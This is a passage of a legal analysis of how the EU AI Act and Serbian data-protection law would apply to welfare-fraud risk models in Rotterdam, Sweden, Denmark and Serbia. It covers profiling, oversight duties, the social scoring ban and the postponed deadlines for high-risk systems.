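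Article 6 of the Act contains an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only carry out a preparatory task. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, even if its output, such as a ranked list of names for investigators, seems preparatory. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. The models in Rotterdam and Sweden evaluated how likely a person was to have broken the rules, which fits that definition well.

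The Danish models also fit the definition of profiling. "Really Single" evaluates whether someone has a partner, and "Model Abroad" whether a pensioner has moved away. Profiling includes analysing the present, so the models qualify even if, as Udbetaling Danmark told Amnesty International, its software does not predict future behaviour. The software discards 98 percent of pensioners in its check for moves abroad, but it still profiles them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that when software marks 1 percent of applications as risky, it has also given the other 99 percent a low-risk profile.

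### Oversight duties and the rights assessment

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in their work. The organisation must also tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

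Rotterdam's list of positions, IDs and scores would hardly have met these requirements, because nobody could have used it to spot a misleading input. But the Act would not have required the city to show the scores to its income consultants, as long as somebody else oversaw the model.

In Denmark, it is less clear who would have to oversee the models. ATP's data unit runs them, while municipal staff investigate many of the flags. If only ATP counts as the user, a municipality might have no duty under Article 26 to train its investigators. But an overseer at ATP who never learns what the municipalities find could hardly judge whether a model works.

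These articles require agencies to make good oversight possible, but they don't limit how many errors reviewers may miss. Even if an agency trains its staff and gives them a button to reject a flag, they might still review cases badly, as the recruiters and lenders did in the European Commission's experiment.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm those groups, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the supervisory authority of the results. This assessment would have made Försäkringskassan consider the effect of delayed payments on parents, but Article 27 does not explicitly require false positive rates for each group or a random sample.

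The 2026 amendments to the Act make such measurements easier. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a new Article 4a lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The article could help the Swedish agencies that were unsure how to study ethnic discrimination without breaking data protection rules, but it doesn't oblige them to study it.

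Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if an agency uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly harms them. Someone in Ceelie's position might not benefit from it, because the final decision in her case was that nothing was wrong. She would have to argue that her selection was itself a decision, as she would under the GDPR.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties for high-risk systems applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. For systems in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027.

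The duties generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. For systems that public authorities use, the original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A SAIG timeline published shortly before the amendments became law gives the same date.

Denmark's models could therefore run without meeting the new requirements until August 2030, fifteen years after the country set up the system. Whether they can depends on what counts as a significant change, because the data unit regularly updates them. Recalculating a model's weights with new data might not count, but switching to another method probably would. This gives agencies a reason not to fix faulty models, since an agency that redesigns one in 2028 has to comply immediately, while one that leaves it alone can wait two more years.

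The old models in Rotterdam and Sweden are out of use, so the dates matter only if the authorities bring them back or build new ones. When Försäkringskassan withdrew its model in the summer of 2025, citing the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems were still a year away, but the Act's bans had already taken effect. (Sweden's privacy authority never ruled on whether the model had been lawful under the GDPR.)

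### Is the Danish system social scoring?

The ban on social scoring has applied to both old and new systems since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5, nobody may use AI to evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that the article covers. It covers bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, and bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The article makes no exception for systems whose results a person reviews.

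In November 2024, Amnesty suspected that the Danish system might fall under this ban, and Udbetaling Danmark rejected the idea. The European Commission didn't publish its guidelines on the ban until February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, but one of their examples is a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud among people who receive household allowances. The agency may not base the estimate on characteristics with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. It may use data that it has collected lawfully and that are relevant to the allowance.

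The guidelines count being singled out for extra fraud checks as unfavourable treatment, even if it causes no particular harm. They support Amnesty on this point and, at least for the purposes of this ban, contradict the Swedish claim that selection puts nobody at a disadvantage.

The Danish authority has the better argument on relevance for most of what is known about its models. Whether two adults share an address clearly matters for a single parent's supplement. The authority says it doesn't collect data from social media, and Danish law permits its use of public registers.

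"Model Abroad" is the most doubtful case, because it uses citizenship and reportedly also whether a person's relatives have ever emigrated. Udbetaling Danmark can argue that a pensioner's own ties to a country are relevant to whether they have moved there, unlike the spouse's nationality in the Commission's example. That argument is harder to make about a relative's emigration. The authority also uses people's contacts with public bodies to work out where they are, and a court might find some of these contacts, such as hospital visits, unrelated to a pension.

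On the available evidence, the Danish system as a whole is probably not illegal social scoring, but individual inputs could be hard to defend. Rotterdam's old model would have been harder to defend because it used opinions about people's motivation and appearance that caseworkers had recorded to help those people find work.

### The Serbian rule on automated decisions

Article 38 of Serbia's 2018 Law on Personal Data Protection closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR. It protects people from decisions that software makes alone if the decisions have legal consequences for them or significantly affect their position. Another law can allow such decisions if it contains suitable measures to protect people's rights and interests.

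The Social Card register probably doesn't profile anyone under the GDPR. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers it profiling to select people above a certain amount because they are thought to be a risk, but not to apply a limit set by law. The register compares a family's property with a legal limit. It might also not count as AI under the EU's AI Act, which generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

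But Article 38 also covers automated decisions without profiling, and stopping a family's assistance has legal consequences. Whether the article applies then depends on what the social worker does. Dinko's Centre accepted his papers and restored his payments, which looks like real human intervention, although it came after he had lost the money. Jelena's Centre stopped her assistance despite official proof that the record was wrong. If staff could not reject the record, or were too afraid to, a court could reasonably find that the software had made the decision and the social worker had only signed it.

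The CJEU's ruling does not bind Serbian courts, but its reasoning would support this conclusion. The ministry tells social workers to treat the register as the authoritative source, so they draw on it at least as strongly as German banks did on a credit score.

If the ministry argued that the Social Card Law permits automated decisions, it would contradict its statements that the register involves no automation and that social workers have full autonomy. It would also have to show that the law protects people well enough. A fifteen-day appeal period is weak protection for someone like Brane, who needed several weeks to prove that a bank balance was false. The Constitutional Court could examine these points in the A 11 Initiative's pending challenge.
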